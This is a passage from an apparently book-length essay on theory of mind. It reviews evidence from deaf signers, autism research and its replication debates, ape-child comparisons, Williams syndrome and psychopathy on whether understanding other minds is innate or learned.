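| Two systems (Apperly and Butterfill) | The baby records where the actor last encountered the object | Success with mistakes about location and failure with mistakes about identity, even in adults' quick reactions |
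| Submentalising (Heyes) | General attention and memory guide the baby's looks | The same looks when a lifeless object that draws attention in the same way replaces the person |

The failed replications most weaken the case for an early concept of belief, which relied on these results. They also count against the two-systems account, which predicts that the early system can handle Southgate's films. Submentalising explains inconsistent results most easily, since small changes to a film could change what a baby notices or remembers. But because it can explain either outcome, neither gives it much support.

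### Growing up without talk about minds

Most deaf children have hearing parents, and few of those parents sign fluently when the child is young. Without fluent signing, a parent can point to a cup but not to someone's mistaken belief about it. Deaf children of deaf, signing parents can discuss other people's thoughts from the start, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of missing conversation rather than of deafness.

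In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a version of the Sally-Anne task to 26 deaf children in Australia, aged 8 to 13 and with normal intelligence. Only about a third passed a test that most hearing children pass by age five. Later studies found that deaf children with fluently signing parents pass at about the usual age. Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children in 2007 and found that those with hearing parents passed late even on tasks that used pictures and needed few words.

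A new language in Nicaragua let researchers study the same question in adults. Deaf children there began to create a shared sign language in the late 1970s, when new schools brought them together. The first pupils had few signs for mental states, and younger pupils developed the language further. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave both groups a false-belief task in which they chose the picture that completed a story. The older signers, then in their twenties, mostly failed, while the younger ones mostly passed. About two years later, the older signers were using more signs for mental states and did much better. The samples were tiny, but most of the older signers had at first failed a task that hearing five-year-olds pass, despite having lived among people for more than 20 years.

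Hilary Richardson and colleagues (2020) looked for a corresponding difference in the brain. They scanned 33 children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language, including 12 deaf children who had first encountered it late, some not until age seven. The right TPJ was less selective for stories about thoughts in the late learners than in native signers of the same age. The late learners' responses resembled those of younger children who had used a language for about as long. Vision seems to matter less. In 2009, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults blind from birth use the same brain areas as sighted people to think about beliefs.

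### Is mind-reading taught like reading?

In 2014, Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith compared mind-reading to reading print. Mind-readers work out thoughts from words, faces and actions, much as readers work out meaning from marks on a page. Both skills take years to learn and depend on help from people who already have them. Parents help children learn mind-reading when they say things like "Grandma thinks we're at home". Heyes accepts that evolution gave us general abilities that make this learning possible, just as it gave us the eyesight that reading requires.

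Several findings suggest that social understanding is partly learned. Children whose parents talk more about mental states do better on theory-of-mind tasks. In training studies, three- and four-year-olds improve after short sessions with words such as "know" and "think", or with sentences such as "Alice believes that the apple is in the box". They improve more than children who spend the same time on something unrelated to language. Culture also seems to matter. Children in individualist societies tend to understand that people hold different opinions before they understand that someone may lack knowledge, while in collectivist societies the order is often reversed. In Samoa, where people traditionally avoid speculating about others' thoughts, Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble reported in 2013 that most children did not pass the false-belief task until about eight. But a 2005 comparison of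 five other cultures found that children began to pass at about the same age in all of them.

Heyes and Frith also cite a 2005 study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins, in which Claire Hughes and colleagues found that differences in environment explained most of the variation in theory of mind. But twin studies, like the correlations between children's test scores, cannot detect a concept that every child inherits.

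Nativists reply that children who fail false-belief tasks have the concept of belief but cannot yet use it well. Kaltefleiter (2022) describes this as the conceptual continuity view, on which theory of mind is present from infancy. Wang and Leslie (2021), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, suggest that people start by assuming that others share their beliefs. This assumption is usually correct, because most everyday beliefs are true and shared. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, a child has to override it. Wang and Leslie found signs of the same bias in the eye movements of both preschoolers and adults during nonverbal tasks. Adults have the concept of belief, so the bias alone can't show that preschoolers lack it.

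Deaf children with little access to conversation might then have had too little practice at overriding the assumption, or too few words to understand the test. Lack of practice does not easily explain the results of the older Nicaraguan signers, who had all their lives dealt with people who held mistaken beliefs. Lack of vocabulary does not easily explain them either, because the picture task did not ask the signers to describe anyone's thoughts. But language may help people to reason as well as to answer. In one experiment, adults who had to repeat speech aloud while solving false-belief problems did almost as badly as three-year-olds, and they did much better when they tapped a rhythm instead. A later study questioned this finding. If the finding holds, the signers could have had the concept of belief but lacked the language to apply it.

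A nativist can also say that conversation triggers the concept instead of teaching it. Kittens that grow up in the dark do not develop normal vision, but we don't conclude that light teaches them to see. The best way to tell triggering from teaching is to check whether the content of the experience matters. If conversation is only a trigger, almost any ordinary amount of it should be enough, and what parents talk about should make little difference. The training studies and the links with parents' talk about minds suggest that content does matter.

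On balance, the evidence suggests that children learn to reason about false beliefs, though they may build on simpler abilities that appear much earlier. By about nine months, babies follow someone's head turn only if that person can see, and they expect a moving figure to take an efficient route to its goal. Some of this may be innate, along with whatever draws newborns to faces, but none of it requires understanding that a belief can be false.

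### Specialisation without a blueprint

Learning could not fully explain the specialisation if only genes could dedicate brain tissue to one kind of subject matter. In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues, including Nancy Kanwisher, tested a version of that assumption with artificial neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the network's mistakes. The researchers trained one network both to recognise people from their faces and to classify objects, without reserving any part of it for either task.

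They then switched off the units that contributed most to one task and measured the damage to both. Switching off the units most important for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and switching off those most important for objects did the opposite. Neurologists look for this pattern, called a double dissociation, in patients, but here it appeared in a system with no built-in face module. The early layers served both tasks, and the later ones became increasingly specialised for one or the other. Other visual categories also became separate to varying degrees.

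Animal experiments suggest that experience can matter just as much in a living brain. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the patches of visual cortex that normally respond to faces, but did develop areas for other categories.

Neither study tested theory of mind. The researchers also chose the network's tasks and labelled every training image with the correct answer, whereas nobody labels the beliefs of the people a child meets. The network therefore shows that specialisation doesn't have to be innate, but not that the human TPJ becomes specialised in the same way.

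The network also leaves out anatomy. The areas for thinking about beliefs lie in roughly the same place in most people, including people born blind, which a nativist might attribute to the genome's influence. But inherited wiring can determine where a skill develops in the brain without supplying the skill. The area that responds to printed words also lies in roughly the same place in most readers, although reading is learned.

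## What does autism show?

If children inherit a mechanism for understanding minds, some might lack it from birth, as some people lack full colour vision. In the 1980s Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, psychologists in London, proposed that autism was such a case. Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from differences in social communication together with repetitive behaviour or narrow, intense interests. Some autistic people speak little or not at all, and others teach or write for a living.

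### The 1985 experiment

The proposal began with pretend play. A child who holds a banana to her ear and says hello has to keep the thought "this is a telephone" apart from what she knows about bananas. Leslie argued that understanding a false belief is similar, because the child has to keep "the marble is in the basket" in mind without believing it. He suggested that both abilities depend on one mechanism. Autistic children tend to pretend less than other children, so if he was right, they should also have trouble with false beliefs.

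In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) tested this prediction with the story of Sally and Anne. They compared autistic children with children who had Down's syndrome and with typically developing children. Verbal age here means the age at which an average child would get the same score on a vocabulary test.

| Group | Number | Average age | Average verbal age | Passed |
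|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | Not measured | 23 (85%) |

The experimenters also asked where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning. Every child answered both correctly, so the children who failed had followed and remembered the story. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to the marble's real location.

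Low general ability could not explain the result. The children with Down's syndrome had lower verbal ages than the autistic children and did worse on nonverbal puzzles, yet nearly all of them passed. The autistic children seemed to have lost one ability and kept the others, which is close to what Fodor meant by characteristic breakdown. Leslie and Frith explained in a 1990 reply to the psychologist Peter Hobson that Leslie considered this part of the child's theory of mind innate. Hobson thought the difficulty began in the emotional exchanges between babies and their parents, through which he believed children first discover that other people have minds.

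An experiment with outdated photographs strengthened the case for a module. In a 1992 study by Leslie and Laila Thaiss, autistic children saw someone photograph a toy and then move it while the picture developed. Nearly all of them could say where the toy was in the picture, although most failed questions about a person's outdated belief. Typically developing four-year-olds found the photograph questions at least as hard as the belief questions. The autistic children could evidently reason about a record that no longer matched the world, unless that record was a person's belief.

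Concluding from these results that a module is missing requires three assumptions. The first is that the children failed because they did not understand belief, not because of something else the test demands. The second is that the difficulty is general among autistic people. The third is that it comes from a problem with an inherited mechanism for understanding minds, not from a problem with a wider ability or a lack of opportunity to learn. Researchers have challenged all three assumptions.

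### The children who passed

Four of the 20 autistic children gave the right answer. If autism consisted in lacking the mechanism, they should have failed too. Baron-Cohen's follow-up study, *The autistic child's theory of mind*, tested autistic children who could already pass the simple task. He asked them what one character thought another was thinking. They did much worse than typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome, and he suggested that autism might involve a specific delay in developing a theory of mind. This weakened the original claim from an absent ability to a delayed one. In 1992 Dermot Bowler reported that most of a group of adults with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis now part of autism, could also answer these harder questions.

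Verbal ability is a good predictor of who passes. In 1995 Francesca Happé pooled results from 70 autistic people, 70 typically developing children and 34 people with learning disabilities. Typically developing children had an even chance of passing at a verbal age of about four, but autistic people did not reach that point until a verbal age of about nine.

Critics see this as evidence that the tests measure language. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, cite one study in which speech comprehension predicted nearly half the variation in false-belief scores and another in which vocabulary predicted nearly three-quarters. In some comparisons, vocabulary predicted success better than an autism diagnosis did. They argue that because difficulty with communication is part of the diagnosis, autistic children could be expected to do worse on any test that depends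 heavily on communication.

But vocabulary can't explain everything, because Happé's results show that autistic people with a verbal age of six do worse than ordinary six-year-olds. The autistic children in the 1985 study also had much higher verbal ages than the children with Down's syndrome who outperformed them. A critic can reply that the story demands skills a vocabulary test does not measure, such as following grammar or understanding what the questioner means.

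Candida Peterson, Henry Wellman and David Liu found more evidence that autistic children have particular difficulty with belief. In a study published in 2005, they gave children a series of increasingly difficult tasks about minds. Deaf children who had learned to sign late mastered the tasks in the usual order, but at older ages. Autistic children tended to find false belief harder than a task about someone hiding their feelings, which other children usually master last. Slow language development would not obviously produce this reversal.

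### Self-control and attention to detail

A child may also point to the real marble because she cannot resist pointing to it. James Russell and colleagues tested this possibility in 1991 with a game in which a child competed against an adult for a chocolate. Only the child could see, through a small window, which of two boxes held the chocolate. The child had to point to a box for the adult to open, and won the chocolate if that box was empty. Many autistic children kept pointing to the box with the chocolate, losing it each time.

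Autistic children found it hard to win a game that required deceiving an opponent. At first this looked like another sign of difficulty understanding other minds. Claire Hughes and James Russell then removed the opponent, leaving nobody to deceive, and autistic children still found the game hard. Their difficulty seemed to lie at least partly in executive function.

The photograph results count against this explanation, since the toy's real location is a tempting answer there too. But as Perner and Leekam objected, an outdated photograph does not misinform anyone about the present. In 2005, Bowler and colleagues used a task closer to the false-belief test. They showed children a toy train that ran automatically to one of two destinations according to a signal. When the signal was wrong, the train went to the wrong place, and the children had to predict where it would go. Among autistic children,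 children with intellectual disabilities and typically developing children alike, those who did well on the train task tended to do well on the Sally task, even after the researchers allowed for verbal age. A train has no beliefs, so success on both tasks may depend on an ability that is not specific to reasoning about minds. Apperly's patients, who passed or failed belief and photograph tests together, also support this interpretation.

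Another account starts from what autistic people often do unusually well. *Forty years on*, a review of Uta Frith's research, describes work by Amitta Shah in which autistic children were unusually good at puzzles such as finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Frith proposed that autistic people tend to focus on details more than on the overall meaning of a scene, a style she called weak central coherence. This explains strengths that a missing theory-of-mind mechanism does not. It may also help to explain some social difficulties, because understanding a conversation often means combining someone's words, tone and expression with the situation. But weak central coherence does not obviously predict that a child will say "in the box".

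Researchers who favour simulation explained autism by proposing that autistic people have less activity in "mirror neuron" networks, which are supposed to respond both when someone performs an action and when they see another person perform it. *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* reports that many of the findings behind this idea have not replicated consistently, and that training programmes based on it have limited support.

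### Failed replications and doubtful tests

Gernsbacher and Yergeau go further and argue that much of the evidence for a theory-of-mind difficulty is unsound. One of their main examples is a 1986 study by Baron-Cohen and colleagues, in which children had to arrange four pictures in order to tell a story. The task used few words, which should have reduced the effect of language. In one story, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear behind her back, and she turns round and finds it gone. Autistic children did poorly on stories of this kind but almost perfectly on mechanical ones, such as a boy kicking a rock down a hill.

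In the original study, autistic and typically developing children differed by about 1.7 standard deviations on the stories about beliefs, which is very large for psychology. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four teams that had repeated the study with the same materials, and the pooled difference was about 0.04. Oddly, the typically developing children in the original study also got fewer than half of the supposedly easy mechanical stories right, and Gernsbacher and Yergeau know of no study that has reproduced that result either.

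They report a similar decline for the Strange Stories test, which asks people to explain why a character told a white lie or made an ironic remark. The early studies found a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, but the pooled difference across more than a dozen direct replications was about 0.23. They also list several studies that found no significant difference between autistic and other children on the Sally-Anne task.

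Scores on the tests are only weakly related, although people who do well on one should tend to do well on another if both measure the same ability. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose which of four words, such as "upset" or "annoyed", describes the expression. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between this test and Strange Stories was only 0.09. Among 395 autistic adults, Baron-Cohen and colleagues found that only skill with language, and not the severity of autistic traits, reliably distinguished high scorers on the Eyes test from low scorers.

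Defenders can answer some of these criticisms. Gernsbacher and Yergeau point out that many other children fail false-belief tasks, including those with specific language impairment, Williams syndrome or epilepsy. Baron-Cohen has accepted that the difficulty may not be specific to autism, but this does not refute the proposal, because children can fail the same test for different reasons. A statistically insignificant result also does not show that there is no difference, especially in a small study. A 1998 meta-analysis by Nurit Yirmiya and colleagues found that autistic people did worse on theory-of-mind tasks, on average, than both typically developing people and people with intellectual disabilities. In 2019, Eva Velikonja and colleagues pooled 75 studies of thinking in autistic adults and found that, of the abilities they compared, theory of mind showed the largest difference, about one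 standard deviation.

These averages are hard to dismiss, but they do not show what the tests measure. Many of the studies that Velikonja and colleagues pooled used tests whose validity Gernsbacher and Yergeau question. *Judging meaning*, a 2020 study, found that scores on tests of grammar and of drawing inferences from stories correlated with scores on tests that might count as theory of mind, and therefore questioned whether autistic people have an isolated difficulty with theory of mind. Most differences in test scores between autistic and non-autistic adults were fairly small, although many of the autistic adults had considerable difficulty in everyday social life.

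Researchers also have good evidence that autistic people understand what others are trying to do. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list 19 such studies. In one, autistic preschoolers recognised an adult's goal and were motivated to help with it. In another, autistic adults inferred a conversation partner's thoughts and feelings as well as other adults did. Baron-Cohen has often described theory of mind as including goals and desires, although a defender can say that the original theory concerned beliefs and that goals are easier to read. A child who cannot predict where Sally will look may still know what she wants and be glad to help her find it. Terms such as "mindblindness" suggest that autistic people notice neither goals nor desires, and autistic writers have objected that this image is both false and harmful.

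### Passing by another route

Many defenders of the theory think that autistic people who pass the tests work out what Sally thinks, perhaps by reasoning in words, instead of seeing it intuitively. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find it implausible that people with communication difficulties would rely on language more than people without them. But the autistic people who pass mostly have good language, which weakens this objection. Their stronger complaint is that researchers can fit any result to the theory. They say that researchers count failing a test as evidence of a deficit, but attribute passing to a trick or to the test being too easy.

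To avoid this circularity, researchers need a test that shows the difference without assuming it. In *Mindblind eyes*, Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2009) showed Southgate's film of the woman and the hidden ball to 19 adults with Asperger syndrome and 17 neurotypical adults (those without autism or a similar condition). The groups had nearly identical IQs and did equally well on spoken questions about beliefs. Nobody asked them anything during the film, and an eye-tracker recorded where they looked when the windows lit up.

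The neurotypical adults looked more at the window where the woman would expect to find the ball. Their average score was 0.42 on a scale where 0 means looking equally at both windows and 1 means looking only at the correct one. The adults with Asperger syndrome scored almost exactly 0. Yet they had looked ahead correctly in the practice films, when the woman was not mistaken. Senju and colleagues concluded that these adults could reason about beliefs when asked to, but did not do so spontaneously.

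Not every measure in the study showed a clear difference between the groups. Thirteen of the 17 neurotypical adults and 8 of the 19 adults with Asperger syndrome looked first at the correct window, a difference too small to rule out chance. Senju and colleagues also described a striking contrast with two-year-olds, who had apparently passed the same test. But the test has since failed to produce reliable results in two-year-olds, and Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues (2024) note in *Spontaneous theory of mind in autism* that some researchers could not reproduce the effect even in neurotypical adults.

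Heyes suggested another explanation. When the woman turns her head, non-autistic viewers may watch her and miss the puppet moving the ball. They would then look at the old location because they themselves think the ball is there. Autistic viewers might be less distracted by the head turn and therefore know that the ball has gone.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, designed a version to test this, with 32 autistic and 30 non-autistic adults. They showed several films instead of one, and added matching films in which the actor's belief was true. Both groups divided their attention in the same way before the actor was due to reach, which does not fit Heyes's explanation. Both groups also did equally well on a spoken test, but the autistic adults did not look ahead in the films about false beliefs. This is better evidence than the original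 study provided. However, Wu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which autistic and non-autistic adults looked differently during the first false-belief film. They then saw the actor act on her mistake, and the difference was gone in the second film. The autistic adults might have started thinking about her belief, or might have learned which window she used.

*Windows to the Social Mind*, a 2025 study of people watching animated triangles, found that autistic and typically developing children moved their eyes in similar ways, while the autistic children gave less fitting descriptions of what the triangles were thinking. This does not contradict Senju's result, because the eye movements in the 2025 study were not predictions. But it suggests that autistic children can differ from typically developing children more in what they say than in how they move their eyes, which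 is the reverse of what the theory expects.

### What compensation costs

Some people reach ordinary social performance by a different and usually more effortful mental route, which psychologists call compensation. Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, use dyslexia as a model. Some people with dyslexia become good readers but still have trouble processing the sounds of words. They may recognise an unfamiliar word by its resemblance to one they know, or guess it from context. They read more slowly than other people under time pressure.

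Livingston and Happé distinguish shallow from deep compensation. In shallow compensation, an autistic person makes eye contact deliberately, or laughs when others laugh, without working out what anyone is thinking. Similarly, a blind person with a white stick can avoid obstacles without forming a picture of the room. Deep compensation would give an autistic person a real understanding of what someone thinks, but by another route, just as a blind person can use echoes to get much the same sense of the surrounding space as vision gives. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* gives the example of using complex mental algorithms to predict other people's thoughts and feelings. A simpler rule might be that someone who says something obviously untrue while laughing is probably joking.

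Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, looked for compensation in 136 adolescents with autism or milder autistic traits that fell short of a full diagnosis. The adolescents described animations in which one triangle tried to influence what another thought. Separately, a trained observer rated their social behaviour in a one-to-one session. The researchers compared 42 adolescents who scored low on the animation task but had good social ratings with 40 who scored low on both.

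| | Low triangle scores, good social ratings | Low triangle scores, poor social ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal IQ | 93 | 84 |
| Executive function (out of 100) | 83 | 75 |
| Self-reported anxiety (out of 108) | 31 | 23 |

The groups did not differ reliably in nonverbal IQ or attention to detail. Among adolescents who scored well on the triangles test of theory of mind, those with good and poor social ratings had similar verbal IQ, executive function and anxiety. So verbal ability and executive function seemed to matter most to social behaviour when performance on the test was poor, as one would expect if social behaviour depended partly on general abilities.

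It is less clear that the adolescents with good ratings had a theory-of-mind deficit to overcome. The researchers counted a triangle score as poor if it was no higher than the median for typically developing adolescents, so at least half of that group would have had poor theory of mind too. The test may also be unsound. According to The Transmitter's *Theory of mind*, what people see in animations of this kind does not always match the researchers' labels. Even if the deficit was real, children who get on better with others may have more chances to develop the skills that IQ tests measure, so social ability could raise IQ scores rather than the reverse.

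The adolescents with good social ratings reported more anxiety, although the difference in total anxiety narrowly missed statistical significance and their parents did not report it. Compensating may make people anxious, or anxious people may try harder to fit in. Autistic adults also describe exhaustion from trying to appear normal, and some diagnosed late in life say they had burnt out. Livingston and Happé predict that shallow strategies will fail when people are tired or stressed, or when a situation is new. They expect deep compensation to hold up better but take longer. These predictions are mostly untested. The most direct test would be to give people a second task that occupies their working memory and see whether compensators' social judgements suffer more than other people's.

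The findings fit the idea that general reasoning can do part of the job of a faster social mechanism, but they do not show that autistic people lack that mechanism. On Apperly and Butterfill's account, autistic people may rely more on the slower of the two systems that everyone has. A follower of Heyes could say instead that the fast skill comes from years of practice, and that autistic people have had less of that practice. Someone who learns a language as an adult may also speak it correctly but slowly, and we would not infer from this that she lacks an innate mechanism for that language.

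### The double empathy problem

In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that misunderstanding happens between people, whereas all the tests so far rest on the assumption that it happens inside the autistic person. In his view, autistic and non-autistic people experience the world differently, so each finds the other hard to understand. He called this the double empathy problem. Non-autistic people rarely notice their own difficulty, because they are the majority and mostly deal with people like themselves.

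Rosanna Edey and colleagues published evidence for Milton's view in 2016. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to show mental states such as mocking or surprising. Non-autistic viewers had more trouble interpreting animations made by autistic people than those made by non-autistic people. If such trouble showed that a person lacked a module for social understanding, these non-autistic viewers would lack one too.

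Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a stronger version of the idea in 2020. They told a story to one person, who retold it to the next, and so on through eight people. Three chains contained only autistic adults, three only non-autistic adults, and three alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved as many details as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost significantly more. The result suggested that autistic people communicate well with one another and that difficulties arise when autistic and non-autistic people communicate.

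But nine chains is a very small sample. In a larger study of 311 adults, Crompton and colleagues reported in 2025 that mixed chains passed on about as much information as the others. That removes the best-known evidence that mixing the groups makes people worse at passing on information. It does not support the older view either, because the autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic chains in both studies. Retelling a story depends on memory and clear speech as well as on understanding the listener, so neither study is much evidence of how people reason about false beliefs.

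Milton's proposal fits well with the view that people learn to read minds. If a child learns from the people around her what a glance or a pause usually means, she will learn to read those people best. The proposal would also fit Goldman's simulation account, since imagining oneself in another person's place works best when the other person is similar. Experience could also tune an innate mechanism to familiar people, but then the two groups' difficulties with each other would be evidence about the tuning, not about whether the mechanism exists.

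### Why autism cannot decide the question

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and the same behaviour can have different causes. In 2006 Happé, Angelica Ronald and Robert Plomin argued that researchers should stop looking for one explanation, partly because twin studies had found that social and nonsocial autistic traits have largely separate genetic influences. Some autistic people may have a specific difficulty with understanding beliefs, others may have trouble with language or self-control, and others may have none of these. If so, researchers who average their scores will find a moderate difference on almost every test, but will not learn which people, if any, lack a mechanism for understanding minds.

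Even a case of autism that impaired only theory of mind would not show where the mechanism comes from. Studies of deaf children suggest that children who miss out on conversation about minds may also pass false-belief tasks late. An autistic child who attends less to faces, or finds conversation tiring, may miss much of the same experience even if the people around her talk a lot. Autism is strongly heritable, but the inherited difference could lie in attention, perception or what a child finds rewarding, and affect theory of mind only through what the child then learns.

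Autism is more informative about the role of general intelligence. The 1985 result, together with Happé's data on verbal age, makes it hard to maintain that children understand false beliefs as soon as they are intelligent enough in other ways. But many autistic adults come to answer questions about beliefs as accurately as anyone else. If they do this by general reasoning, then such reasoning can predict other people without a specialised social mechanism, at least when there is time to think. That would bear on whether a machine could do the same.

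## Are skill with people and skill with machines separate in humans?

Some autistic adults may predict other people by general reasoning. If everyone did this, people who are good at understanding machines should also be good at understanding people. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought people often had one skill without the other, and wrote in 1920 that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. Researchers have since looked for evidence that the skills are separate by comparing humans with other apes, studying disorders that affect one skill more than the other, and correlating people's test scores.

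### Children and other apes

Humans are better than chimpanzees at both mechanics and conversation, perhaps because they are more intelligent in general. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested that explanation on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. All three groups took the same physical and social tests. In one physical test, they had to find a hidden reward from the noise it made. In the "theory of mind" tests, they had to follow someone's gaze and work out what an adult had tried and failed to do. None of the tests involved a false belief.

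If humans just had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on all the tests. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tests** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
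| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tests** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that make human thinking distinctive.

The result is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Much of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from the test of learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials. Without that test, the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. On the physical tests, chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward, but children were better at the three causal tests that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be special in understanding hidden causes of any kind,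 including thoughts.

The testers were also human, and the primatologist Frans de Waal objected in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* that the toddlers were therefore dealing with their own species. He and three colleagues pursued the dispute in a letter to *Science*, *Comparing social skills of children and apes* (2008). Herrmann and colleagues had already answered that earlier studies using these social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. The children were also shyer than the apes with new people and objects, so shyness does not seem to have held the apes back. Herrmann and colleagues add that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tests and better on social ones. But people have bred dogs to live with them, so the comparison could equally suggest that the social tests measure skill with humans.

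*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists further differences between the groups. The apes sat behind mesh or bars, were between 3 and 21 years old, and had grown up in sanctuaries, while the children came from families who pointed things out to them every day. In an earlier study of pointing, the apes as a group did worse than children, but the only two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that infant chimpanzees in enriched nurseries developed better social skills than those in standard ones.

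Some of these differences weaken the comparison less than others. A cage should hinder an ape on physical tests too, and the chimpanzees did about as well as the children on those. Age is also unlikely to explain everything, because Wobber (2014) compared the development of children with that of chimpanzees and bonobos and found that certain social skills emerge especially early in humans. Upbringing is a harder problem, because daily experience of pointing would help with the social tests in particular. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave the same tests to apes raised in close communication with humans. These apes did better than conventionally raised ones, particularly at communication, and scored much like the children in Herrmann's study. *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons* (2008) argues that careful experiments can still compare species validly. I think Herrmann's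 results show that children are unusually ready to learn from people, but give a poor estimate of how large the inherited difference is.

A separate social skill should also show up in differences between individuals, with those who do well on one social test doing well on others. Herrmann's team later analysed 15 of the tests and found separate physical and social factors in the children, but not in the chimpanzees. But *A Modular Mind?* notes that a single factor could not explain the chimpanzees' scores. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, published in 2026, reports on 48 apes tested repeatedly over a year and a half. Their scores on nonsocial tests correlated with one another, but their scores on social tests correlated neither with the nonsocial scores nor with one another. Either apes have several unrelated social skills, or the tests do not measure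 social skill well.

### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are often strikingly friendly, even with strangers. The syndrome affects between one in 7,500 and one in 20,000 people, according to *Developmental changes in mental rotation ability and visual perspective-taking*, and results from the loss of about 25 genes on chromosome 7. Most people with it have an intellectual disability. Their language is relatively good, but they find it very hard to copy a pattern with blocks. This combination of traits made the syndrome look like the opposite of autism.

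*Dissociating intuitive physics from intuitive psychology* (Kamps, Julian and colleagues, 2017) tested that idea on 16 adults with Williams syndrome and 16 typically developing children, aged about nine on average. The two groups had similar scores on an intelligence test. In one task, participants watched a video of an unstable tower of blocks and said which way it would fall. In the other, they watched a child playing with Lego and said whether the child was alone or with a friend who was out of view. The adults with Williams syndrome did as well as the children on the social task, but scored about 20 percentage points lower on the tower task, where they performed like four-year-olds.

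Autistic people showed the reverse pattern in several earlier studies, so the two conditions together look like a double dissociation. Kamps and colleagues conclude that people understand objects and minds through independent systems.

The social half of their evidence is thin, however, because someone can tell that a child is playing with a friend from glances and pauses, without thinking about what either child believes. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reported in 1995 that most people with Williams syndrome passed false-belief tasks, but the study lacked a well-matched comparison group. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan later found that fewer children with Williams syndrome passed than children with other intellectual disabilities. They proposed that the syndrome spares the perception of social signals, such as expressions, but not reasoning about beliefs. Some later work found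 that only a subgroup had trouble with false beliefs. Williams syndrome therefore spares sociability and some social perception and weakens spatial and physical reasoning, but it does not especially protect theory of mind.

The loss may not be specific to physics either, since a person who struggles with all spatial problems will struggle with towers. Kamps and colleagues reply that people with the syndrome can perceive how objects are arranged, and that predicting a fall also requires a sense of weight and gravity. But they did not give the same participants a spatial task without physics. Karmiloff-Smith raised a deeper objection, that a brain which has developed differently from birth may do everything differently, so it cannot reveal the parts of a typical brain. Kamps and colleagues found that towers that were hard for the children were also hard for the adults with Williams syndrome.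 This suggests that the two groups used a similar method, but 16 people per group is too few to rule out different ones.

Other evidence does support a specialised ability to reason about objects. In *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics*, Mitko, Navarro-Cebrián and colleagues (2023) gave people several physics tasks with quite different scenes. Those who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and spatial reasoning did not explain this.

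Even if the two systems are specialised, they may work together. Liu, Outa and Karakose-Akbiyik (2024), in *Naive psychology depends on naive physics*, give the example of someone shuffling across a frozen lake. Only an observer who knows that ice is slippery can tell that this person badly wants to reach the other side and is nervous about crossing. The researchers predict that people who are good at physical reasoning will be better at judging how much effort an action takes or what someone can see, but no better at reading a facial expression. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* supports the idea that the systems are specialised but work together. Many brain areas responded more to people or more to objects, but a surprise that involved both, such as a person passing through a solid object, activated areas of each kind.

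### Knowing what someone feels and being moved by it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) from affective empathy (feeling something in response). The neighbour on the stairs had both, while the burglar needed only cognitive empathy.

Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse, comes close to the burglar's profile. In 1996 James Blair and colleagues gave the Strange Stories test to 25 psychopathic prisoners and 25 other prisoners, who did equally well. The next year Blair's team showed pictures to 18 psychopathic and 18 other prisoners while measuring the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with emotional arousal. The psychopathic prisoners reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. They seemed to understand other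 people well enough but to be less affected by their suffering.

Alice Jones and colleagues compared this profile with autism in a 2010 study of 96 boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but said they would care less if they hurt someone. The autistic boys found it harder to work out what others were thinking but reported as much concern as typically developing boys. These reports don't prove how much the boys would actually care.

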